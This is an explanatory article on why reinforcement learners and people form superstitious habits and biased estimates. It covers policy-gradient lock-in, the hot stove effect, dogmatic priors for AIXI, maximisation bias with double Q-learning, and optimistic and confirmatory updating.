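Without a baseline (b = 0), a reward of 1 strengthens whatever action the learner has just taken. With four equally likely actions and α = 0.1, the probability of the first action chosen rises from 0.25 to about 0.27. The expected change in each preference is zero, because the increases and decreases cancel as they do in reward-inaction, but each individual learner's preferences still drift.

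If the reward is always 1, using the average reward as the baseline makes r − b zero at every step. The preferences then don't change, each action keeps its probability of 0.25, and no superstition forms. When rewards vary, the baseline only reduces the problem. The variance of each chance movement in the preferences is proportional to the average of (r − b)², which is q without a baseline and q(1 − q) with an exact one, where q is the probability of reward. The baseline cuts this average from 0.9 to 0.09 if reward comes nine times in ten, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 if it comes half the time. The same issue arises when language models are trained on random rewards, because the training methods are related to this one.

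Whether such a drift can become permanent depends on how quickly the learner's probability of choosing other actions falls. Suppose the learner happens to repeat one action t times, and let p be its probability of choosing that action again. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines the committal rate as the largest exponent k for which tᵏ(1 − p) stays bounded as t grows. The probability of repeating the action for ever is the product of the successive values of p, which is zero if the successive values of 1 − p add up to infinity.

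For the plain policy gradient without a baseline, the committal rate is 1. The chance of doing something else falls like 1/t, and these chances add up to infinity, so the learner eventually tries another action. This calculation involves only the repeated action and its reward, so it also holds when all actions give the same reward. But the switch can take a long time. With two actions, α = 0.1 and a constant reward of 1, a learner that started undecided has about a 5% chance of switching on its next choice after 100 repetitions, and about 0.5% after 1,000. Under reward-inaction, the chance after 100 repetitions is about one in 75,000.

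A faster related method, the natural policy gradient, adds α(r − b)/p to the chosen action's preference and leaves the others unchanged. Mei and colleagues describe it as the prototype for several widely used algorithms, including PPO. Without a baseline, every rewarded repetition raises the preference by at least α times the reward, and the chance of doing something else shrinks exponentially. Mei and colleagues prove that this learner can lock on to any action, including the worst.

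Their proof assumes that one action is best and that each action always gives the same reward, and they leave the case of noisy rewards open. If every action gives a reward of 1, the result is more extreme, and the learner must eventually lock in to a single action. Whatever its current policy, the chance that it will repeat its most likely action forever from that point is at least some fixed positive number, and it keeps facing this chance until it locks in.

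Mei and colleagues also show that faster learning carries a risk of lock-in. In a broad class of algorithms that learn only from their own choices, an algorithm either is certain to find the best action but approaches it at a rate no faster than 1/t, or approaches it faster but sometimes fails permanently. They offer this as one reason the same program can do well or badly depending only on its random starting numbers. A program prone to accidental habits therefore isn't necessarily the result of a programming mistake, since an engineer may accept some failed runs in exchange for faster learning.

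### Why a low baseline breeds habits

Subtracting a baseline is usually meant to reduce variance, but Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show in *Beyond variance reduction* that it also changes how readily the learner commits to an action. They gave a natural policy gradient learner two actions, one with a reward of 1 every time and the other with a reward of 0, and set the baseline at −1. The worthless action then scored 0 − (−1) = 1, so choosing it made it more likely. Although the rewards depended on the action here, the learner strengthened every choice it made, as it would under free reward. After 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs were stuck on the worthless action at three increasing step sizes.

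To rule out variance as the explanation, Chung and colleagues used three actions that paid 1, 0.7 and 0. They found the baseline that minimises variance, then moved it by 0.5 in either direction, which raises the variance equally. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs they plotted settled on the action that paid 0.7, while with the higher one, all 15 ended on the best action. A low baseline makes r − b positive for a mediocre reward, so the learner favours the action that earned it, whereas a high baseline makes r − b negative and pushes the learner to try something else. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that the natural policy gradient is guaranteed to find the best action when the baseline equals the policy's own expected reward, and it examines this effect through the committal rate.

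The same thing happened in a larger task. Chung and colleagues placed an agent in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the best in the farthest room. When they lowered the baseline by 1, the agent settled into a policy that reached no goal within the time limit and so earned nothing.

Besides a higher baseline, Chung and colleagues discuss two other remedies. One is to force the learner to try every action often enough, and to correct the updates for the extra tries. They prove that this leads to the best action whatever the baseline, if there is a single best action. If all actions give the same reward and there is no baseline, the preferences still wander at random, and the policy can strongly favour one action for long periods before shifting back. The other remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy spread out. It stops the learner from committing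 fully even to a good action. But under noncontingent reward no action is better than the others, so the bonus just moves the policy back towards equal probabilities.

### Credit for whatever came just before

So far reward has strengthened only the latest action. When reward comes late, a learner has to credit earlier actions too, often by using eligibility traces. Each action's trace jumps to 1 when the learner takes that action and shrinks by a factor λ at every later step. Each prediction error changes every action's value estimate by α × prediction error × that action's trace.

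Suppose a learner takes five different actions and then receives a reward that only the first of them produced. These are the traces at that moment:

| Action | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last, just before the reward | 1 | 1 |
| One step earlier | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two steps earlier | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Three steps earlier | 0.512 | 0.008 |
| Four steps earlier (the cause) | 0.410 | 0.002 |
| Share of all credit that goes to the cause | 12% | 0.1% |

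With α = 0.1 and a prediction error of 1, the slower decay raises the estimate of the last, useless action by 0.1 and that of the real cause by 0.041. A faster decay gives credit to fewer useless actions, but almost none to the cause. No setting of λ separates causes from useless actions, because the trace depends only on how recently the learner took each action. The learner has to try other actions in the last four steps to find out that they work just as well.

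Animals seem to use recency too, though not exclusively. Miller, Freeman and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Credit Assignment in Mice*, trained twelve mice to turn a wheel left or right for cherry- and grape-flavoured drinks. For each mouse, one flavour depended on the choice. Turning the wheel in one direction earned it often and turning it in the other earned it rarely, and the directions swapped from time to time. The other flavour came with the same probability whatever the mouse did, so its ΔP was zero.

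A learner that credits any reward to its latest action would repeat a turn after either flavour. One that knows how the task works would ignore the free flavour. Over 198 sessions, the mice behaved somewhere between the two. They were more likely to repeat a turn after the free flavour alone than after nothing, but the flavour they controlled had a stronger effect. This is cleaner evidence of misplaced credit than the pigeons gave, because Miller and colleagues measured how each kind of reward affected later choices instead of judging the form of a ritual. However, the misplaced credit only influenced choices from trial to trial, which is well short of a fixed habit.

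### Larger batches in a video game

Game developers have encountered this problem. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained with PPO to play a skating game in which teams of three compete to carry a ball round a track and score. Every member of a team received the same reward when the team made progress, and the same penalty when the opponents did, so a player skating aimlessly at the far end of the arena shared the reward for a teammate's goal. The developers judged that this left the agents "susceptible to superstition" and increased the batch size, the amount of play used in each update, to prevent it.

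Larger batches make an accidental habit slower to form, but not impossible. If each update averages N independent choices, the chance pushes under noncontingent reward mostly cancel, and their variance falls to 1/N of what it was. With batches of 100, a typical push is a tenth as large. But Mei and colleagues note that their results, including the lock-in of the natural policy gradient, hold for batches of any fixed size. If the engineer also raises α in proportion to the batch size, as is common, most of the benefit over the same amount of play disappears. And because averaging removes only the effects of luck, no batch size helps with a useless move that regularly accompanies success.

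Iskander and colleagues put more weight on another measure, which they call imperative for overcoming superstition. They blocked each agent from selecting actions it could not currently perform, such as a move still on its cooldown timer. Selecting such an action does nothing in the game, but the learning rule would still reinforce or discourage it based on whatever reward followed. Before they added the block, training was unstable, and with penalties switched on the agents eventually stopped acting. Their report records what experienced engineers thought necessary, but it gives no measurements of agents trained with and without either change, so it is unclear how much superstition each one removed.

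The table sets out when noncontingent reward fixes a habit under each rule, and what an engineer can do about it.

| Learning rule | When a habit locks in | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward-inaction, fixed α | Always in the end, if reward ever comes | Count failures against the action; shrinking steps leave only a partial preference |
| Reward-penalty | Only if reward never fails to come | Penalise some successes too |
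| Greedy value learner starting from zero | At the first reward | High starting estimates; choice probabilities that vary smoothly with the estimates |
| Value learner that picks the highest estimate but sometimes explores | Estimates even out, but a favourite can persist if reward is constant | Choice probabilities that vary smoothly with the estimates |
| Plain policy gradient, no baseline, constant reward | Never for good, but one action can dominate for very long periods | Average-reward baseline; entropy bonus; larger batches or smaller steps to slow the drift |
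| Natural policy gradient, no baseline, constant reward | Always in the end | Average-reward baseline; entropy bonus |
| Either policy gradient with an exact average-reward baseline | Not if reward is constant; varying reward still causes drift | Entropy bonus; larger batches to slow the drift |

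## Why do learners keep false beliefs about actions they have stopped trying?

A greedy learner whose first reward comes from one button may never press the others, so its estimates for them stay where they started. Its estimate for an action it has tried can also stop changing, if the first results were bad and it avoids the action afterwards. Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on one, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. They offered it as an alternative to the usual view that people and organisations avoid risk and change because of their character or culture.

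The effect appears with as few as two draws. Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true value is 0. The learner estimates this value by averaging the rewards so far, and it stops trying the option as soon as the average is negative, or after two draws.

| Payoffs | Probability | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −1, then stops | 1/2 | −1 |
| +1, then +1 | 1/4 | +1 |
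| +1, then −1 | 1/4 | 0 |

The average final estimate is −0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = −0.25, so the estimates are biased downward. This happens because a learner that starts with good luck draws again, which tends to pull its estimate back towards zero, while one that starts with bad luck never makes the second draw that might have corrected its estimate.

Every learner here calculates correctly, and the payoffs aren't skewed. Four typical learners make six draws in total, and the six payoffs add up to zero. The bias appears because the estimates of the two learners that stopped at −1 are as firm as the others', even though each rests on a single draw.

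A learner can undervalue an option without giving it up entirely, if it tries the option less after poor results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that draws twice from an option whose payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first average is positive, the learner draws ten more times, and if it is negative, only once more. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero. This happens because ten more draws shrink a first average of +1 to about +0.17 on average, while one more draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67. Denrell proves that the bias also affects learners that give more weight to recent payoffs, as the update with a fixed α does. The bias fades if the learner keeps drawing, but it can be large in the short run.

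Denrell gives the example of a firm that hires fewer graduates from a university after a few of them disappoint. The firm will tend to underrate that university even if it judges every graduate fairly, so its low opinion is not evidence of prejudice. Psychologists have used the same reasoning to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

### Which way the bias goes

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that many common learning algorithms underestimate every option on average. Their proof requires two conditions. First, an algorithm that would choose an option after poor results must also choose it after better ones, other things being equal. Second, when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's past results must not affect which of the others it picks. Greedy choice meets both conditions, with or without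 some random exploration.

With the coin-toss machine from earlier, the effect appears after three presses. The learner presses each button once, then uses its third press on whichever paid more, or on the left one if they tie. Each button's true value is 0.5, but the learner's estimate averages 0.4375 for both.

Since both estimates are too low by the same amount, it may seem that the learner has no false idea about which button is better. But learners differ in which button they favour. On average, the button that gets the third press has a final estimate of 0.625, and the neglected one has an estimate of 0.25. So the typical learner believes that its choice of button matters, when it doesn't. The favourite's estimate was 0.75 before the third press brought it closer to the truth, whereas the neglected button's estimate had no chance to recover. (The favourite starts too high partly because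 picking the highest of several noisy estimates inflates it, which is a separate source of bias.)

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, derive a formula that gives both the direction and the size of the error for any one option:

bias = −Cov(final estimate, number of draws) / average number of draws

The covariance is positive when high estimates go with many draws. In the two-draw case, it is 0.375 and the learner makes 1.5 draws on average. This gives −0.375/1.5 = −0.25, as before.

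The formula also allows an upward bias. If the learner stopped after its first +1 instead of its first −1, its average estimate would be +0.25. Shin and colleagues give the example of someone who alternates between two options and stops when a particular one first succeeds. If that option succeeds half the time, its average estimate is about 0.69. Someone who tries a remedy until it works, and then stops keeping count, would overrate it in the same way. Shin and colleagues therefore consider the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners. The paper's result holds when the option and the time are both fixed in advance, but an analyst who looks only at the winner when the experiment ends may well find an overestimate.

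### False links between two qualities

Selective sampling can also create a false correlation between two features of the same option. Denrell and Le Mens (2011) show that whether this correlation is positive or negative depends on how the learner combines the features when deciding whether to choose the option again.

Suppose a café's food and its service are each good (+1) or bad (−1) with equal chance on every visit, independently of each other. Each customer returns once, but only if the food or the service was good the first time, and forms an impression of each by averaging over their visits. Across many customers, the correlation between the two impressions is about +0.28, because customers who found both bad never come back to revise their low opinions of both. If customers return only when both were good, the correlation is about −0.24, because those who had good food with bad service,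 or the reverse, keep their mixed impressions unchanged.

### The best possible learner can still get stuck

The hot stove effect can lead even a learner that follows the best possible plan, and recognises that a few bad draws prove little, to abandon the better option for good.

Suppose a safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. A new button gives either 1 or 0, and the learner knows that its chance of giving 1 is either 80% or 20%, with both equally likely. The learner values reward in each round at 0.9 times the same reward one round earlier. The best plan is to press the new button until its failures outnumber its successes by two, then use the safe button forever. The learner gets no new information about the new button while pressing the safe one, so quitting remains the best choice.

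If the new button is the good kind, the probability that its failures will at some point outnumber its successes by two is (0.2/0.8)² = 1/16. The learner then settles permanently on the worse option, even though it has made no mistake. A more patient learner, which values each later round at 0.99 times the one before, should wait until failures lead by three, which lowers the chance of abandoning a good button to 1/64. The economist Michael Rothschild similarly concluded in 1974 that a shop that experiments optimally with its prices may still settle permanently on the less profitable one.

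The learners' beliefs are nonetheless accurate on average. In a group of 32 learners with a discount factor of 0.9, half might have a good button and half a bad one. On average, one of the sixteen with a good button gives up, as do all sixteen with a bad button. By Bayes' rule, each of these seventeen learners puts the chance that its button is good at 1/17, which matches the actual proportion. The other fifteen become almost certain that their button is good. The average final belief across all 32 is one half, the same as at the start.

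But slightly more than half of the learners, 17 of 32, end up thinking less of their button than they did at the start. Among the sixteen learners whose button really is good, the average belief that it is good is 16/17, not 1. We miss this error if we average over every case the learner thought possible.

Denrell proves that the average final belief equals the prior average under any sampling rule, because a Bayesian learner that expected its belief to rise or fall would already have adjusted it. He also proves that when payoffs and priors are normal and a good start leads to more draws, most learners end up below the prior average. In his simulations, 53% did so when the payoff variance equalled the prior variance, and 58% when it was five times as large. The low beliefs stay closer to the prior average because they rest on few draws, while the high beliefs are fewer but further from it,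 so the overall average does not change.

### Lightning and the river

In the cases so far, the learner stopped trying an action because of bad luck. People may also avoid an action because someone taught them to fear it. Fudenberg and Levine (2003), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, ask which of these fears can last among patient, rational people who learn only from their own experience.

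The starting point is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone does what is best given their beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything they see, but may be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. A Nash equilibrium also requires each person to be right about what would happen if they alone changed their action. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, Levine's book for general readers, gives the example of a government that keeps inflation high because it wrongly believes low inflation causes high unemployment, and so never finds out that it is wrong.

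In Fudenberg and Levine's lightning game, people grow up believing that lightning strikes anyone who commits a crime. In fact, it is equally likely to strike everyone, so ΔP is zero. If nobody commits a crime, nobody sees evidence against the belief, which makes this a self-confirming equilibrium. But it won't last among patient people. A young person with some doubt has good reason to try a crime, because if nothing happens, he can profit from crime for the rest of his life. Most young people would soon learn that committing a crime doesn't make lightning more likely to strike them.

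The ancient Babylonian Code of Hammurabi used a more elaborate threat. Its second law had an accused man leap into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the authorities put the accuser to death, and the accused took the accuser's house. Fudenberg and Levine reduce this to a game with three steps:

1. A suspect decides whether to commit a crime.
2. If he does, a witness either names him or falsely accuses someone else, from which she gains.
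3. The accused goes into the river and drowns with probability p, guilty or not. If the accused survives, the authorities punish the witness.

The witness wrongly believes that the river always spares the innocent. Suppose p is 0.5, punishment lowers either person's payoff by 10, the crime is worth 3 to the suspect and a lie is worth 2 to the witness. Telling the truth gives her −5 on average. She expects to be punished for certain if she lies, which would give her 2 − 10 = −8, so she tells the truth. In fact, lying would be better, because it would give her 2 − 5 = −3 on average. Since the witness tells the truth, committing the crime would give the suspect 3 − 5 = −2 on average, so he does better not to commit it.

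Young suspects still try a few crimes, but they learn that crime leaves them worse off, which is true as long as witnesses are honest. The witness holds the false belief, and she could discover that it is false only by lying. She can lie only after someone commits a crime, which rarely happens when most people obey the law.

Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the river ignores guilt, and values each later round at 0.99 times the one before. Lying once would lower her expected payoff by about 2.75. If one lie settled the question and the river did ignore guilt, she would gain 2 each later time she testified. After allowing for the 95% chance that she learns nothing useful, those gains are worth about 9.9 today if she testifies every round, so she should lie to find out. If she expects to testify only once in a thousand rounds, they are worth about 0.01, which is too little to justify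 the expected loss from lying.

Fudenberg and Levine describe this difference by counting steps away from the usual course of events, in which nobody commits a crime. Testing whether lightning punishes criminals takes one unusual act, a crime, while testing whether the river punishes false accusers takes two, a crime and then a false accusation. A false belief that takes two unusual acts to test can survive because the person who could test it seldom has the chance, and so gains little from knowing the answer.

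The river is essential. If the court punished whomever the witness named, and never punished the witness, the norm would depend on suspects believing that witnesses tell the truth. But a witness who has nothing to fear will lie, and a suspect can learn this by committing a single crime. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that Hammurabi's law, as they simplify it, uses "the greatest amount of superstition consistent with patient rational learning".

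Their theorem shows only that the river belief can last. It covers games in which each person moves at most once, and its proof uses starting beliefs strong enough to withstand a moderate number of contrary observations. The witnesses also learn nothing from one another. A witness who could watch other people's trials would see innocent people drown without having to lie herself.

Fudenberg and Levine also limit the argument to witnesses who come upon crimes by accident, because a witness who could commit the crimes herself would have as many chances to lie as she liked. However patient people are, the belief survives if crimes with other causes are rare enough, but a fixed crime rate will undermine it if people are patient enough. They also say that their game is only loosely based on the real Code, so it explains how such a belief could survive but is not evidence about what happened in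 Babylon.

### A fear that no evidence can touch

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent that expects a bad outcome from an action and never tests that expectation, even though it could try the action at every step. The agent is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives each a prior probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for studying what unlimited reasoning can achieve.

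For any computable policy, however bad, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow that policy. The prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment with a trap and ε/2, where ε is a small number, to the agent's ordinary beliefs. The trap environment behaves as those beliefs predict as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the reward is zero from then on.

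While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so the probability it gives the trap stays at 1/(1 + ε). With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent can expect at most ε/(1 + ε) from leaving the policy. If ε is 0.05, it is about 95% sure of the trap and expects at most 0.048 from leaving. It will stick to a policy worth 0.1 even if some other action would earn 1 every time. It leaves only if it comes to expect almost nothing from the policy.

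This agent can get stuck without any bad luck, unlike the learner that gave up on the new button. It gives every environment some probability and would update correctly on any evidence it met, so it isn't closed-minded in the usual sense. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, but generally not those of actions it doesn't take, so it can end up in the same position as the government that never tries low inflation.

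Leike and Hutter argue that the definition of AIXI allows this prior, and that no agreed standard for a natural prior rules it out. They present it as an unlucky or adversarial choice, so their argument doesn't assume that a designer would choose it deliberately. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that don't include the agent's overall mixture of beliefs. It pairs each environment with a more probable copy that contains the trap.

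### What forced exploration corrects, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to make the learner try neglected actions from time to time. If it has four actions and picks one at random in 10% of rounds, it tries each neglected action about once in 40 rounds. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, an estimate needs about seven tries to lose half its error, which takes about 280 rounds. This is slow, but the learner eventually corrects a bad first impression of any action.

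If the best action gives an average reward of 0.8 and the other three give 0.4, the random choices reduce the learner's average reward by 0.03 per round, or just under 4% of the maximum. This loss continues long after the learner has found the best action. When reward is noncontingent, exploration does not reduce the average reward.

A learner can explore more efficiently by concentrating on actions it knows little about. Nie and colleagues compared greedy choice with an algorithm that favours options it has rarely tried. They used three options with average payoffs of 2, 1.5 and 1, and ran each algorithm 1,000 times for 500 rounds. The exploring algorithm soon stopped underestimating the best option, but under greedy choice the underestimate levelled off without disappearing, because some runs stayed on a worse option. Both algorithms could go on underestimating the worse options. This matters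 little if the only goal is reward, but it matters a great deal to a scientist who later uses the records to judge a treatment. Nie and colleagues recommend correcting the estimates for how the algorithm chose its samples, or collecting separate data to estimate the payoffs.

Learners can also save reward by exploring less over time, but this can leave some false beliefs almost untested. Suppose that in round t a suspect tries a crime with probability 1/t, and a witness who sees one lies with probability 1/t. The expected number of crimes, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, is infinite, so crimes never stop. A false accusation requires both a crime and a lie, so the expected number of false accusations is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, or only about 1.64. That is far too few to teach a population that the river's verdict does not depend on guilt. If the crime and the lie each have a constant 1% chance instead,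 false accusations continue, but on average only once in 10,000 rounds.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to AIXI. The agent then picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.05, it would pick an environment from its ordinary beliefs about once in 21 draws, and might then try the action it has been avoiding. If there is no trap, it learns this and can look for something better. If the trap is real, it loses every later reward, and it could not have found out beforehand whether the trap was real.

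## Which biases come from the way estimates are updated?

The customer who never goes back to a café and the witness who never lies lack the evidence that would correct them. Other errors persist despite plenty of evidence, because the rule that turns evidence into estimates distorts it. Researchers have given several of these errors names that suggest human failings, though some of them resemble those failings only in name.

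### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and a learner's estimate of each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two is +1 in three of the four possible cases and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5. A learner that judges its situation by its highest estimate will therefore be too optimistic, an error engineers call maximisation bias.

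Q-learning, one of the most widely used value-learning algorithms, judges situations in this way. When action a in situation s brings a reward r and leads to situation s′, the algorithm makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where max picks the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. Any overestimate in s′ passes back to the action that led there. Suppose one door leads out of a building and another leads to a room with two levers, and neither the exit nor the levers ever pay anything. If the estimates for the levers are as noisy as those above, the learner will on average value the door to the levers at 0.5γ and the exit at 0. It will tend to choose the levers, as if going through that door earned something.

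Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first analysis of this bias. If the estimates for m equally good actions have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is ε/3 for two actions and about 0.82ε for ten. The overestimate is greatest when all actions are equally good, as they are under noncontingent reward. It vanishes when one action is so much better than the others that no error could change which estimate is highest.

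Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot to steer round an obstacle to a goal that gave a reward of 1. Their most successful method failed completely once γ reached 0.98. When γ is that high, moving one step nearer the goal raises the true value by only about 2%, so a small overestimate can make a step in the wrong direction look like progress. One of their less successful networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the robot could never receive more than 1.

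The bias can be just as large without a neural network. In *Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt (2010) tested Q-learning on a roulette game with 170 possible one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and the option to leave the table for a payoff of zero. After 100,000 rounds in which it tried every bet, the algorithm estimated the value of each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so a player who trusted those estimates would keep betting instead of leaving.

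The estimates stay high because every bet's target includes 0.95 times the highest estimate, which a lucky win on a single number raises early on. With van Hasselt's step size of 1/n, the nth update removes only 0.05/n of an error that all the bets share. Even if no new errors arose, the estimates would lose only about a fifth of their inflation between rounds 1,000 and 100,000. A step size that shrank more slowly still left the bets valued at about $9.60.

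Forced exploration helps a learner that has given up on an action too early, but it doesn't solve the problem of overestimation. For a simple test problem with k noisy actions, *ADDQ* (2025) gives a lower bound on the overestimate that holds for every sufficiently exploratory way of choosing actions. After n rounds, the bound is on the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the spread of the rewards, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

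### Separate estimates for choosing and judging

Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, and let each experience update only one of them, picked at random. When the learner updates A, it uses A to pick the best next action but takes that action's value from B:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α[r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)], where a* is the action with the highest Q_A in s′

When the algorithm updates B, A and B swap roles. In the example with two worthless actions, A's highest-rated action usually has an estimate of +1 in A. But B's estimates come from different experience, so its estimate of the same action is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, and averages 0, the correct value.

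Double Q-learning can underestimate the highest action value when the actions differ in value. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and the learner knows this, while another is worth 0 but each of the two sets of estimates, A and B, is equally likely to put it at +1 or −1. The true maximum is 0.5. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimate in a single set, which is 1 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, so it averages 0.75. Double Q-learning uses A to pick an action and B to value it. Half the time A wrongly picks the worthless action, which B values at 0 on average. Otherwise A picks the better action, valued at 0.5, so the overall average is 0.25.

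In roulette, double Q-learning came close to the correct values much sooner than Q-learning and did not underestimate them much. In a small maze with very noisy rewards, it found far better routes than Q-learning, even though its estimate of the starting square's value was hardly more accurate. A learner can choose well with wrong estimates if those estimates rank the actions correctly.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found the same bias in DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. It overestimated its future score in all 49 games they tested. The games contained no randomness, so the errors came from the network's approximations. Their Double DQN picks the next action with the current network and values it with an older copy. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, it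 raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%. In two games, DQN's scores fell just as its overestimates began to rise sharply, which suggests that the bias itself hurt performance. But DQN played Pong perfectly while overestimating slightly, and Double DQN lowered the Centipede score from 63% to 21%.

Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation because an older copy of a network shares many of its errors, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) warns that replacing an overestimate with an underestimate isn't always an improvement. Its method takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then the highest of those values across actions. With two independent estimates for each of the worthless actions above, the result averages −0.125 instead of 0.5, and with three it averages −0.53. The designer can therefore adjust the bias by changing the number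 of estimates.

People make the same error for the same reason. Van Hasselt relates maximisation bias to the winner's curse, in which the company that wins an auction tends to be the one that most overestimated the value of what was for sale. Both the company and the algorithm select the highest of several noisy estimates and treat it as accurate. The roulette learner, however, resembles a compulsive gambler only in behaviour, since nothing in the experiment suggests that maximisation bias is why gamblers keep playing.

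### Good news and bad news

A learner may also respond more strongly to good news than to bad. Suppose it uses a step size α⁺ after a positive prediction error and a smaller one, α⁻, after a negative one, and an action pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin. Half the tries raise the estimate by α⁺(1 − Q), and the other half lower it by α⁻Q. The estimate comes to rest, apart from fluctuations, where these balance:

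α⁺(1 − Q) = α⁻Q, so Q = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

If a learner updates its estimate at a rate of 0.3 when outcomes are better than expected and 0.1 when they are worse, the estimate settles around 0.75 when the true value is 0.5. More tries don't correct this. Smaller rates in the same ratio, such as 0.03 and 0.01, give the same 0.75 with less fluctuation. If reward comes with probability p, the estimate settles around pα⁺/(pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻), where α⁺ and α⁻ are the two rates. Using equal rates in a program removes the bias.

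At least some people seem to learn in this lopsided way. In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017) asked 50 people to choose repeatedly between pairs of abstract symbols that paid €0.50 or nothing. They worked out which learning rates best reproduced each person's choices. The average rate was 0.36 for good news and 0.22 for bad. Among another 35 people, who could win or lose €0.50, the rates were 0.45 and 0.18.

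The averages combine two halves of the first group that learned differently. Equal rates described one half better. In the other half, the average rates were 0.27 for good news and 0.04 for bad news, so bad news had almost no effect. By the formula above, a learner with those rates would value a symbol that paid a quarter of the time as if it paid about 69% of the time. When both symbols in a pair paid a quarter of the time, people in this half preferred one symbol more strongly than the others did, although neither was better. When one symbol was better, they did no worse than the others.

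*The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* cites similar results in several species to argue that beliefs and values are updated by a shared mechanism. Researchers have since looked for the same lopsided updating in language models that learn from rewards described in a prompt. But *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* notes that studies of people have reached different conclusions about whether good or bad news counts for more. Part of the difficulty is that researchers have to infer learning rates from choices. Someone who starts with low expectations will have more pleasant surprises, so an analyst who assumes the wrong starting expectation can also infer the wrong rates.

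### Outcomes that favour the choice

If people see only the result of their own choice, good news about it also confirms that they chose well. To separate a general taste for good news from a bias towards confirmation, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, also showed 20 people what the symbol they rejected would have paid. People learned more from wins by the symbol they chose and from losses by the one they rejected. A general taste for good news would have made them learn more from the rejected symbol's wins than from its losses.

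A model with two learning rates, one for outcomes that supported the choice and one for outcomes that went against it, fitted the data better than a model with four separate rates. It also fitted better than a model in which people tended to repeat their choices whatever the outcome. This tendency, called perseveration, is still a serious rival explanation for unequal learning rates, and *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* tries to separate the two.

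This kind of updating can create a false preference even when the learner sees everything. Suppose two actions each pay 1 or 0 on separate fair coins, the learner sees both results every time, and it always chooses the action with the higher estimate. These are the resting estimates for as long as it keeps the same favourite:

| Updating rule | Favourite | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
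| 0.3 for good news, 0.1 for bad | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 for results that support the choice, 0.1 for the rest | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The optimistic learner in the middle row overrates both actions equally, so it has no lasting reason to prefer either. The last learner acts as if its preferred action were rewarded three times as often as the other. There is no true difference between the actions and no evidence is missing, so the update rule alone sustains the error. Participants in the headache-drug experiment similarly misjudged a complete set of records.

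Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how lopsided the rates must be before such a learner can get stuck on the worse of two options. Call the reward probabilities p₊ and p₋, and let b be the rate for confirming results divided by the rate for the others. The critical value is

b = √[(1/p₋ − 1)/(1/p₊ − 1)]

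Confirmation bias can support a false preference only if b exceeds 3 when the options pay 75% and 25% of the time, or 1.5 when they pay 60% and 40%. When the options are equal, the threshold is 1, so any confirmation bias will support a false preference, although a run of luck may still reverse it.

Confirmatory updating could also sustain a false belief about a cue. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* considers cues that lead people to expect more or less pain but carry no information about the stimulus. Even if such a cue changes how much pain people feel, its influence should fade as they learn. But if they learn more from trials that fit the cue than from other trials, the influence can last or even grow.

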